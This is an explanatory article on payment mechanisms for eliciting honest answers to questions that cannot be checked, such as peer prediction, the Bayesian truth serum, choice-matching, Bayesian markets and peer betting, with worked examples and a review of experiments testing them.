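Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each question has a true yes-or-no answer, that all the questions look alike in advance, and that people who make an effort are right at least half the time. They also assume that people don't know whose answers the organiser will compare with their own. Under these conditions, full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If there is even a small chance that a trusted person answers each question honestly and with better than even accuracy, this is essentially the only equilibrium.

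The guarantee depends on people having no other shared evidence. Suppose half the claims come from famous authors, and both reviewers say "favourable" for exactly those claims. They agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% on different ones, so they earn $500 each, four times as much as honest readers. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and mention a proposal to check some answers against the truth, which isn't possible for a question about 2100.

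### More than two possible answers

The scheme also has trouble with graded answers. Suppose reviewers rate risks as low, medium or high, and their honest ratings coincide as follows:

| | Other says low | Other says medium | Other says high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer says low | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Reviewer says medium | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Reviewer says high | 2% | 8% | 40% |

Honest reviewers give the same answer 64% of the time when they assess the same risk and 38% of the time when they assess different ones, so they earn $260. If both say "medium" whenever they mean "low", those figures rise to 80% and 50% and they earn $300, so the payment rule rewards them for discarding information.

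Shnayder and colleagues solve this with correlated agreement, which counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Low and medium count as a match here because they coincide 8% of the time, against 6% by chance. Honest reviewers now earn $300, and they would earn the same if they merged the two ratings, because low and medium match exactly the same answers. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more than honesty under this rule, and that ignoring the evidence always earns less.

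The organiser only needs to know which answers tend to go together, and can estimate this from many questions. To see how often the problem arises, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other's work. The older method's condition, that each answer makes every different answer less likely, held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. In about half of all the questions, no two grades tended to go with the same set of answers, so merging grades would have reduced the students' payments under correlated agreement.

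### Kong's determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a mechanism that needs no knowledge of how answers are related. It requires two people and at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so four are enough for yes-or-no questions.

The organiser splits the four questions into two pairs. For each pair, a two-by-two table counts how often both people said "yes", both said "no", or they disagreed in either direction. The organiser then calculates the table's determinant:

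(both "yes") × (both "no") − (first "yes", second "no") × (first "no", second "yes")

With two questions, the determinant is 1 if the people agree on both and their shared answer changes from one question to the other. It is −1 if they disagree on both and each person's answer changes. Otherwise it is zero. The payment is the product of the two determinants.

Suppose a person reports "yes" evidence correctly with probability *x* and "no" evidence correctly with probability *y*. Compared with honesty, this multiplies each expected determinant by x + y − 1, and therefore the expected payment by (x + y − 1)². This factor is never more than 1, so honesty earns at least as much on average as any other strategy, whatever the other person does. The factor is 1 for someone who is honest or who always swaps the labels, and 0 for someone who ignores the evidence.

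*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines "dominantly truthful" in this limited sense and also requires honesty to strictly beat uninformative answers when the others are honest. If the other person always says "yes", every strategy earns zero on average. This tie is why the earlier proof, which applies to single questions, does not rule out the mechanism.

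The idea is to pay for the information that one person's answers carry about another's, since distorting an answer can't add information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no payment based on a fixed number of questions can exactly equal Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, on average, because its formula involves logarithms. The determinant only requires multiplying and subtracting probabilities, which makes an exact payment possible.

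Kong assumes that each person uses the same strategy for every question. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that honesty is still an equilibrium but no longer dominant, and that people can do at least as well without using their evidence. For example, if two people see the same four questions in the same order and both answer "yes, no, yes, no", both determinants are 1 and they earn the maximum without reading anything. If that maximum were $1,000, honest reviewers of the scientific claims would earn about $16 on average.

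### Risky payments and rankings

Payments also vary widely around the $16 average. An honest reviewer would receive nothing 93% of the time, gain $1,000 about 4% of the time and lose $1,000 about 3% of the time. The organiser could add a flat fee to prevent losses, but a risk-averse reviewer might still not want to maximise the average.

In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) look for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a person at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty does. This would suit anyone who prefers higher scores, including someone who only wants to reach the threshold for a prize. They find that no existing mechanism naturally provides this guarantee without strong assumptions, and they design one that does for yes-or-no signals.

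People's evidence is also usually more detailed than the answer they have to give. A reviewer may be 55% or 95% convinced but must answer "yes" or "no". *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* notes that Kong's mechanism is generally not truthful in this situation.

Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, addresses the problem for rankings, such as people's rankings of a language model's answers that are used to train it. The mechanism pays each person according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Yu proves that honesty meets the stronger guarantee under several standard models of how people rank things. The proof that honesty also beats other joint strategies assumes that people don't coordinate on the items' labels, for example by all listing the items alphabetically, which would produce perfect agreement.

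## How does the Bayesian truth serum work?

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, works even if the organiser doesn't know the respondents' common prior. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of people will choose each answer. The organiser pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted.

### The two parts of the score

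For each answer, let *x* be the share of people who give it and *m* the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) Let *y* be the share that one particular respondent predicted. That respondent's score is:

ln(x / m) for the answer they gave

\+ the sum, over all possible answers, of x × ln(y / x)

The first line is the information score. If 40% of people give an answer and the average prediction was that 20% would, everyone who gave it gets ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer rarer than predicted gets a negative score.

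The second line is the prediction score. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so it penalizes inaccuracy. It applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the shares of answers, so respondents do best by reporting the shares they expect.

The information score rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. People who liked a film usually give a higher estimate of how many others liked it than people who hated it do. The average prediction combines both groups' estimates, so each group expects its own answer to be more common than the average prediction.

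### The score on the scientific claim

In the example of the scientific claim, a reviewer with favourable evidence expects 66% of the others to have it too, and one with unfavourable evidence expects 41%. If a large crowd answers and predicts honestly, the information scores are:

| | Claim is sound | Claim is unsound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who say "favourable" | 80% | 30% |
| Average prediction for "favourable" | 60.3% | 47.5% |
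| Score for saying "favourable" | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| Share who say "unfavourable" | 20% | 70% |
| Average prediction for "unfavourable" | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| Score for saying "unfavourable" | −0.63 | +0.34 |

A reviewer with favourable evidence thinks the claim is 73% likely to be sound, so they weight the two columns by 73% and 27% and expect to score about +0.08 by being honest and −0.37 by lying. A reviewer with unfavourable evidence weights the columns by 22% and 78% and expects to score about +0.12 by being honest and −0.29 by lying.

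Honesty also has a higher expected score for people who know they are in the minority. When 90% of claims are sound, a reviewer with unfavourable evidence expects only 34% of the others to answer "unfavourable". But reviewers with favourable evidence predict 22%, so the reviewer still expects that answer to be more common than the average prediction. The reviewer's expected score is +0.11 for honesty and −0.19 for lying.

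If the claim is sound, adding the prediction score gives honest reviewers with favourable evidence a total of +0.24 and those with unfavourable evidence a total of −0.95. The gap of 1.19 is the natural logarithm of 73/22, the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to the truth. Somebody who had checked the claim and applied the logarithmic rule would have found the same gap. In a large crowd of honest people with separate pieces of evidence, the truth serum therefore ranks people as the logarithmic rule would, although the organiser never learns the answer.

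The reviewers' total scores average zero, so the organiser has to add a flat fee if nobody is to lose money on average. Each reviewer still has a reason to read the paper. If the others read it and answer honestly, a reviewer who skips it and guesses as well as possible scores about −0.22 on average. At $1,000 per point, reading the paper is worth about $220.

### What does the theorem assume?

Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, meaning that when everyone else is honest, any other answer or prediction lowers a person's expected score. The proof assumes that people have a common prior, that the crowd is large enough, and that two people hold the same belief if and only if they received the same signal.

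Without a common prior, respondents can expect their own opinion to be rarer than predicted. Suppose a reviewer with unfavourable evidence has always thought other reviewers lenient, and expects 85% of them to say "favourable" but still to predict 66% or 41%, as before. This reviewer expects a score of about +0.32 for saying "favourable" and −0.89 for honestly saying "unfavourable". Lehmann notes that respondents in publicly available data often have very different priors.

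Specialists can face the same temptation because they know more than the others. An expert who finds a subtle error may be sure that 80% of reviewers will miss it and say "favourable". According to the first column of the table, the expert then expects +0.28 for lying and −0.63 for honesty. "Unfavourable" now covers two kinds of people with different beliefs about how others will answer. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) describes Prelec's remedy, which is to offer four answers: expert and yes, expert and no, non-expert and yes, non-expert and no.

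The incentive also disappears if people can't learn anything about others' answers from their own. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of gender. Everyone knows roughly what share of people are women, so men and women make the same prediction, and neither answer is more common than predicted. The organiser can restore the incentive by asking for gender and favourite drink together, as long as nobody knows in advance how the two are related.

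Honesty is a best choice only if the others are honest too. Like peer prediction, the truth serum has equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels or ignores the evidence. Under the truth serum, swapping the labels earns exactly the same score as honesty.

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that the method can reward lying in a small group. In their example with three people, a respondent expects to score −0.45 by answering honestly and +0.30 by lying. Prelec's formula for finite groups adds one imaginary respondent for each possible answer, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It also leaves the respondent and one other person out of each comparison. With three people, that leaves one real answer and two imaginary ones. The imaginary answers pull the observed share towards 50%, so the more common opinion looks rarer than people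 predicted.

By the same formula, an honest answer scores higher than a lie if at least four people answer in the example of the scientific claim, but at least six must answer in Witkowski and Parkes's example. The minimum depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

### Why does it need categories?

The truth serum counts how many people give the same answer. If forecasters can state any probability, one may say 7%, another 8% and a third 12.5%, and each answer may appear only once. The organiser would learn little from comparing such tiny shares with the shares respondents predicted. Respondents would also have to predict a share for every possible probability.

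An organiser can offer ranges instead, such as "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%". But forecasters who believe 2% and 9% then give the same answer, even though they probably have different expectations of how the crowd will answer. This violates the condition that people who give the same answer share a belief. The score also treats all wrong answers alike, so a forecaster who moves from the lowest range to the middle one gets no credit for being closer to the truth than someone who moves to the highest.

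Another way to recover a probability is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the chance at least 5%?" Lehmann considers asking 100 such questions and concludes that this would be extremely cumbersome and tiring. Baillon suggests dividing a large sample into groups and asking each group one of the questions. This reveals how opinions are distributed across the crowd, but not any one person's probability.

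### A version for three people

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works for any group of three or more if the question has only two possible answers. If Ann, Ben and Carol review the scientific claim, for example, the organiser knows that a favourable signal should raise a reviewer's prediction, but not what that prediction should be.

1. Ann says "favourable" or "unfavourable", and predicts what share of people will say "favourable". Ben and Carol do the same.
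2. The organiser takes Ben's prediction and moves it up if Ann said "favourable", or down if she said "unfavourable". The size of the move is the distance from Ben's prediction to the nearer end of the scale. If Ben predicted 66%, the result is 100% or 33%.
3. The organiser treats the result as Ann's forecast of Carol's answer and applies the quadratic score.
4. Ann's own prediction earns a second quadratic score, also against Carol's answer.

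If the reward for the third step is $1,000 and Ben and Carol are honest, Ann expects $711 from telling the truth about favourable evidence and $586 from lying. If her evidence is unfavourable, she expects $684 from telling the truth and $531 from lying.

The adjustment works because Ben's prediction always lies between the two beliefs that Ann could hold if she also knew his evidence. Suppose Ben's evidence is favourable. Ann would then expect a 74% chance of "favourable" from Carol if her own evidence were favourable too, and 52% if it weren't. Ben's prediction of 66% lies between these figures, so the raised forecast is closer to 74% than the lowered one is, and the lowered forecast is closer to 52%. Under the quadratic score, the expected loss depends only on the forecast's distance from Ann's belief, so she prefers the adjustment that follows from an honest report.

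This version also prevents large losses. In the original, someone who predicts that nobody will give an answer gets a score of minus infinity if anyone does. In this version, the two scores add up to between zero and $2,000. The respondents still need a common prior, and Witkowski and Parkes's method works only for questions with two answers. Radanovic and Faltings later extended it to more answers by assuming that people who hold an opinion always expect it to be more common than anyone else does.

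### Choice-matching

Cvitanić and colleagues wanted a rule that works for any number of answers and is easier to explain. In choice-matching, each respondent answers the question and predicts the crowd's answers, and the organiser scores the predictions with a proper rule. The payment is:

λ × (own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction score of the others who gave the same answer)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the organiser chooses. Respondents can't change how well other people predict, but their answer determines whose predictions they are paid for. They do best by giving the same answer as the people whose predictions they agree with, and those should be the people who share their opinion.

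In the example of the scientific claim, reviewers with favourable evidence predict that 66% will say "favourable". If one of them said "unfavourable" instead, part of that reviewer's payment would depend on the predictions of people who expect 41%. With $1,000 at stake under the quadratic rule, the reviewer expects those predictions to earn $64 less than predictions of 66%, so lying reduces the reviewer's expected payment by $32 if λ is one half.

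If any possible answer gets no votes from the other respondents, the organiser pays nothing. This removes the reward for agreeing to say "favourable" every time, but every answer on the list then needs a realistic chance of being someone's honest opinion. The smallest workable group has two more people than there are possible answers, so four people are enough for a yes-or-no question. In a large survey, most people can skip the prediction and earn the average score of those who gave the same answer.

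Cvitanić and colleagues show that the serum doesn't require people with the same opinion to have identical beliefs about the crowd, as long as their beliefs are closer to each other's than to those of people with different opinions. Respondents may still lie if they think another group predicts the crowd's answers better. In a survey about occupations, for instance, people may claim to be labour economists because labour economists probably know how common each job is.

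The second task can be a prediction about something other than the crowd. Lehmann imagines asking what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and pairing that with a question about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Suppose people who expect little fusion in 2100 give the milestone a 10% chance, and people who expect a lot give it 40%. A sceptic who pretends to be an enthusiast is then paid partly for a forecast of 40%, which costs the sceptic $45 on average if λ is one half and $1,000 is at stake.

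This method pays people in 2030 for an honest answer about 2100, but it works only if their beliefs about 2100 are related to their beliefs about 2030. Someone who expects fusion to arrive in 2070 may be as doubtful about the 2030 milestone as someone who expects it never to arrive. The two would then give the same short-range forecast, and neither would lose anything by claiming the other's opinion about 2100.

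### Bayesian markets

Many people find it hard to predict how a crowd will answer, and few can follow a payment formula with logarithms. Baillon replaces the prediction with a decision about whether to trade. In a Bayesian market, the organiser creates an asset whose value depends on the share of people who answer "yes". If the asset is worth $1,000 when everyone answers "yes", it is worth $600 when 60% do.

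People answer "yes" or "no", and the organiser then draws a price at random. Anyone who said "yes" may buy at that price, and anyone who said "no" may sell. Everyone trades with the organiser, who sells to the "yes" group only if most of the "no" group want to sell, and buys from the "no" group only if most of the "yes" group want to buy.

Reviewers with favourable evidence expect the asset to be worth $664, and those with unfavourable evidence expect $411. If everyone is honest, both sides want to trade only when the price is between these figures. A reviewer with favourable evidence who answers "favourable" expects an average profit of $32, counting the draws in which no trade happens. If the same reviewer answers "unfavourable", they can only sell the asset for less than the $664 they think it is worth, so they refuse and earn nothing. If everyone gives the same answer, there is nobody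 to trade with.

The organiser doesn't need to know the prior, because respondents decide which prices are attractive. A version for small groups needs four people. It sets the asset's value using three other people's answers and cancels the trade if all three agree. Respondents still need roughly similar priors, and the organiser has to subsidise the profits.

Baillon proposes using these markets for events that nobody can verify in a forecaster's lifetime, such as whether people will discover extraterrestrial life before 2200. The market can elicit a "yes" or "no", but a forecaster who puts the probability at 5% and one who puts it at 45% would presumably both say "no".

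### Peer betting

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) simplifies the bet further. The organiser announces the share of "yes" answers that everyone expects in advance. People who say "yes" earn the actual share minus the announced share, and people who say "no" earn the announced share minus the actual share. Respondents place their bet by answering a single question.

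Before seeing any evidence, the reviewers expect 55% of answers to be "favourable". A reviewer who sees favourable evidence raises that estimate to 66%. If each answer is scored at $1,000 per 100 percentage points, this reviewer expects to earn $114 on average by saying "favourable" and to lose $114 by saying "unfavourable". Honesty therefore pays $227 more than lying. A reviewer who is embarrassed by the honest answer should still prefer to give it if they would pay less than $227 to avoid doing so.

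A reviewer who doesn't read the paper expects to earn nothing from either answer. Reading it raises the expected payment to $125, provided the others read it too. If half of the others guess at random, saying "favourable" 55% of the time, the actual share of "favourable" answers moves only half as far from 55%. The gain from reading then falls to $62.50, so reviewers who skip the paper weaken everyone else's incentive to read it.

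The organiser has to know the right starting figure, which brings back part of the problem that the truth serum solved. In this example, any figure between 41% and 66% separates the two groups. If the organiser announced 35%, reviewers with either kind of evidence would expect the actual share to be higher and want to say "favourable". Baillon and colleagues suggest using last week's result for a repeated survey, or 50% for a new question where people have no reason to expect one answer more than the other. Experts asked about a long-term risk usually do have such a reason, because they have some idea of what their colleagues think.

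*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) instead has respondents bet on whether one item, such as a film they have seen, will get a better rating than an item chosen at random. These bets don't require a common prior, but they are more complicated and still reveal only one of two signals.

### Picking the correct answer

All these payments are meant to make people say what they think. An organiser who receives honest answers still has to decide which to believe when respondents disagree, and the majority can be wrong. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed what is usually called the "surprisingly popular" method, which selects the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted.

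A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is the state's best-known city, and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict on average, even if most people say "yes". *Bayesian truth serum*, a page from Prelec's laboratory at MIT, describes such predictions as a way to reveal what people know about other people's knowledge.

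The same thing can happen with scientific claims. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the evidence is favourable 90% of the time for sound claims and 60% of the time for unsound ones. Most reviewers will then say "favourable" whether or not the claim is sound.

| | Claim is sound | Claim is unsound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who say "favourable" | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction (ordinary mean) | 77% | 73% |
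| Majority's answer | Favourable | Favourable |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Favourable | Unfavourable |

The method uses the same two questions as the truth serum, but the organiser doesn't have to pay anyone by the truth serum's formula. It works equally well on honest answers from volunteers. An organiser could also pay by that formula and then report the majority's view instead of the method's answer.

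Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, use a Bayesian market for both jobs, with the organiser trusting whichever side makes a profit. In the example above, reviewers with favourable evidence expect 78% of answers to be "favourable" and the rest expect 66%, so at a price of 72% the first group will buy and the second will sell. If the claim is unsound, the actual share is 60% and the sellers profit, so the organiser trusts the minority who said "unfavourable".

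These methods can't correct an error that affects everyone's evidence. If all the reviewers rely on the same faulty dataset, the fault will affect both their honest answers and their predictions of each other's answers. The surprisingly popular answer can also be wrong when people underestimate how common a mistaken belief is. If 10% of people believe a false rumour and the average prediction is 5%, the method will select the rumour.

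## Have these mechanisms made people more truthful in experiments?

The evidence that these mechanisms work is sparse and weak. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and the experiments on them, and does not yet recommend using any in science, policy or business. Lehmann mainly blames their complexity, because a payment rule can't influence people who don't understand it, and most of these rules are very hard to explain to participants. The proofs behind the mechanisms assume that people know how their answers affect their pay and expect everyone else to be honest.

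Honesty is also hard to measure when nobody can check the answers, so experimenters either ask questions whose answers they secretly know or look for a shift in responses that greater honesty would explain.

### A Halloween game

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 online workers, who played children collecting sweets at Halloween. The children visit a house where either 20% or 70% of the sweets are M&M's, with equal chance, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. In the first version, three people played 20 rounds together. The clown compared each player's answer with that of one of the other two, chosen at random, and paid as follows:

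| Player's answer | Other player says "M&M's" | Other player says "gummy bears" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "M&M's" | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| "Gummy bears" | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The players earn an average of 91 cents a round if all three are honest and $1.50 if they all say "M&M's" every time. At the start, players in 8% of the games were all saying "M&M's" regardless of what they had received. By the end, players in about 46% of the games had settled on this strategy, while players in only 5% had settled on honesty.

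Whether honesty pays more than lying depends on what the other players report. If the other two players are honest, a player with a gummy bear expects 90 cents for telling the truth and 57 cents for lying. But if one of the others always says "M&M's", the same player expects 60 cents for telling the truth and $1.04 for lying.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make coordinated lying less attractive. When both kinds of agreement paid $1.50, players settled on "gummy bears", the slightly more common sweet, in 36% of the games and on honesty in fewer than 4%. In a four-player version, unanimous answers paid only 15 cents, while honesty would have paid an average of 50 cents. Players settled on a unanimous answer in hardly any of these games, but they didn't settle on honesty in any of them either.

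Players who earned a flat 90 cents a round were much more honest. Two-thirds of them told the truth in all 20 rounds.

The game made it unusually easy to learn to lie. People played the same round 20 times, saw a summary of the others' answers after each one, and knew that the clown didn't mind false claims. The players on a flat fee played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with. An organiser who asks each expert one question and keeps the answers private would make coordination harder. Lehmann adds that telling the truth took these players no effort, which favours the flat fee. The fee might do worse on questions that take research.

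### Invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) had more success with the truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. They asked people which names, films, brands and scientific terms they recognised, without telling them that a third of the items were invented.

In their first experiment, 133 people took the survey in university laboratories. In the serum groups, the top-scoring third won $25, while people in the other groups had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a random draw. In the second experiment, 117 students took a similar survey online. The serum groups earned money according to their score on each item, and the others earned a flat 25 cents. In both experiments, some people also earned a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason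 to lie. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No serum, no bonus for claims | 20% | 24% |
| No serum, bonus for claims | 42% | 55% |
| Serum, no bonus for claims | 14% | 13% |
| Serum, bonus for claims | 14% | 16% |

The serum groups claimed to recognise almost as many real items as people with neither the serum nor the bonus did, so they weren't simply saying "no" to everything.

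People can sincerely claim to recognise an invented item. In the second experiment, 54% of the serum group without a bonus said they recognised "interjunction", probably because it looks like "interjection". Another supposedly invented item, "capacitance", is a real term in physics. The serum reduced claims to recognise it by 27 percentage points, and some of the claims it eliminated may have been true.

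The first experiment also showed how much the serum depends on people already being honest. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had earned a bonus for claiming to recognise items but had not heard of the serum. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23 on average, while denying it scored +0.08. People had exaggerated more than the group predicted, so the formula would have rewarded them for lying.

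### The formula or the promise?

Weaver and Prelec told the serum groups that an MIT professor had recently invented a scoring method, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that people who told the truth would score higher overall, but did not show them the formula. Most other tests of the truth serum have relied on similar assurances. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that such experiments test the assurance more than the serum. People who hear only the assurance will behave the same way whatever formula the organiser uses afterwards.

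In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked people to toss coins and roll dice and report the results, with extra pay for reporting heads and high numbers. Assuring people that honest answers would score better reduced the exaggeration. But people can't learn from their own coin toss how others will answer, so the truth serum itself gave them no incentive to be honest, and the improvement probably came from the assurance. Showing people their scores as they went along added little.

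Assurances have also made hypothetical votes about donations more realistic, but by very different amounts. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to a US arts agency. The majority's decision was binding for one group. The others voted hypothetically, some of them with the serum. *A penny for your thoughts* (Barrage and Lee, 2010) reports similar votes by students on two causes, and the table uses Lehmann's averages of those results.

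| Share voting to donate | Weaver and Prelec | Barrage and Lee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding vote | 44% | 40% |
| Hypothetical vote | 76% | 81% |
| Hypothetical vote with the serum | 47% | 66% |

The serum closed about nine-tenths of the gap between hypothetical and binding votes in the first study, but little more than a third in the second. Barrage and Lee called their version "faith-based" because they told people what the serum was for but not the theory behind it. Warning people that hypothetical answers tend to be too generous worked equally well. The assurance about the serum affected only women and inexperienced participants, so it may not work on a panel of seasoned experts.

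Other trials found little or no effect. Lehmann describes one from 2022, in which Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. The serum group gave the same answers as a group paid a flat fee. When one answer was already selected, the serum made people slightly less likely to keep it.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier finding that the serum changes people's answers to philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. They found no significant difference between answers given under the serum and answers given for a flat fee, but there may have been little dishonesty to correct, since few people have a reason to lie to a stranger about philosophy. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers, which the serum requires,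 changes a person's own. An experiment that compares the serum with an ordinary survey could therefore mistake the effect of making predictions for an effect of the incentive.

### Scores without a promise

Weaver and Prelec tried to separate the effect of the formula from that of the assurance in another experiment with invented names. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They did not ask for honesty, but showed people the payments after each answer.

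Over the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had heard the assurance in the previous experiment and 24% for people on a flat fee. They improved with practice. In the last quarter of the survey, they claimed fewer invented items than either of those groups, although only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant.

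This is some of the best evidence that the serum's payments can encourage honesty without the assurance. But Weaver and Prelec took the payments from the previous experiment, where people had heard the assurance and mostly answered honestly. The 27 newcomers were in effect learning from payments based on other people's honest answers. A group with no earlier answers to draw on would first have to produce its own honest ones, which the Halloween players failed to do.

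Lehmann concludes that the assurance reliably improves accuracy, which seems slightly too strong given the trials that found no clear effect. The assurance can also be false, because the serum's assumptions may not hold. In at least one study, from 2019, honest answers did not maximise people's expected earnings. Participants who discover that the assurance is false may stop trusting the organiser. Specialists who can read Prelec's paper are probably more likely to discover this than survey volunteers.

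Explaining the payment rule in full would be more honest but could make people less truthful, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found with the binarized scoring rule. *Belief Elicitation*, an early version of their study, reports error rates above 40% among people with clear information about the incentives. The binarized scoring rule is for answers an experimenter can check, and most mechanisms for uncheckable answers are harder to explain.

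### Do people work harder?

In peer betting, people bet that their answer will be more common than an announced figure. The rules are simple enough to explain, and Baillon and colleagues explained them to 210 students in a test of the method, without hinting that honest answers would earn more.

Each student saw ten pairs of virtual boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin toss had made one box in each pair the "actual" one, and the student had to guess which. In one pair, the boxes held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls between them, with more than 60 of the yellow balls in the first box and more than 40 of the blue balls in the second. Before guessing, students could see one ball drawn from the actual box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits.

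One group earned a flat £3.25. A second group started with the same amount, then gained 20p for each correct choice and lost 20p for each wrong one. The peer-betting group also started with £3.25, but their gains and losses depended on other people's choices. If the announced figure for a box was 60% and 82% of the others chose it, each person who picked it gained 22p.

Students in the peer-betting group were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than those on a flat fee. Paying for correct choices raised the rate by 23 points, so peer betting produced roughly two-thirds as much extra effort. The estimate for peer betting is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 27 points.

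In all three groups, students who saw a ball usually picked the box it pointed to. They had no reason to lie, so peer betting helped by getting more of them to gather evidence before answering. This is encouraging for distant forecasts, because delaying a reward discourages people from doing research long before it discourages them from answering honestly.

### When nobody knows the true answer

Baillon and colleagues also used peer betting in a survey of students in the UK during the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked about eight breaches of safety guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The announced figure for each question was the share of people who had admitted to that breach the week before.

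Peer betting raised admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing last week's figures to people paid a flat fee had no clear effect. The increase appeared in a survey that asked whether something had happened at least once in the past week, but there was no obvious difference in a parallel survey that asked about "at least twice".

The extra admissions may not have been honest. The first week's announced figures came from people on a flat fee, so anyone who guessed that peer betting would encourage others to confess could expect to profit from confessing too, whether or not they had broken the guidance. The second week's figures came from people who had already faced peer betting, yet admissions were still higher, which weakens this explanation.

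Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026) faced a similar difficulty in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, when they asked people in Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. Choice-matching ties part of a person's outcome to the people who gave similar answers, in this survey through a second question about spending money on reforestation. People offered more for the panels under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey.

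The higher figure could be more or less honest. In the donation experiments, hypothetical answers were too generous, so a further rise would have made them less accurate. But people may understate what they would pay if they expect their answer to set their tax bill.

Choice-matching also requires people who value the panels differently to differ predictably in their spending on reforestation. Lehmann reports that only 54% of respondents in a separate survey expected those who valued the panels more to spend more on reforestation, and up to 25% expected the opposite.

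Results for other mechanisms are mixed. A variant of the truth serum slightly improved the quality of the grades students gave each other's work and of the data online workers reported about themselves. In a separate trial, a Bayesian market, which resembles peer betting, made no difference to honesty. Lehmann thinks researchers need more experiments to explain why two such similar mechanisms performed so differently.

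### Forecasting experiments

Some researchers have tested these mechanisms by comparing forecasts with real events. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of unlikely events. According to Lehmann, people rewarded for being close to the crowd's combined estimate were more accurate than people simply asked for their opinion, and about as accurate as those rewarded with the ordinary quadratic score. Forecasters who gave their beliefs through lists of yes-or-no choices took twice as long as those who used simpler formats such as text boxes, and more of them dropped out.

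In a 1,284-person trial, Karger and colleagues (2021) paid one group more for accurately predicting superforecasters' forecasts. These people were significantly more accurate than those who were simply asked for their opinion. They were slightly less accurate than people rewarded based on real outcomes, but that difference was not statistically significant. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

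The trial was a favourable test because ordinary online participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters also earned rewards based on real outcomes, so they still had an incentive to be right. On a question about 2100, each group's rewards would have to depend on the other group's forecasts.

Mandal and colleagues (2020) tried to test peer prediction for long-range forecasting, but Lehmann finds their evidence unconvincing. On average, the online workers in every group made larger errors than someone guessing at random. Their payments also depended on average forecasts from an earlier tournament, whose members were rewarded for accuracy, so the workers weren't really being compared with each other. Mandal and colleagues found that combining peer prediction with ordinary scoring kept people more engaged. They inferred that it would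 also produce the most accurate long-range forecasts, but their experiment did not test this.

### Experts, high stakes and distant questions

Most of these participants were students or online workers, with a few exceptions. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. Those who heard that the truth serum rewards honesty admitted to more of them. The psychologists were reporting their own past conduct, which takes less research than forecasting a distant event.

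Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could check whether they were accurate. Lehmann warns that skilled forecasters may be better than ordinary participants at coordinating their answers. Experts may also leave out what only they know, because they don't expect it to affect the other team's median.

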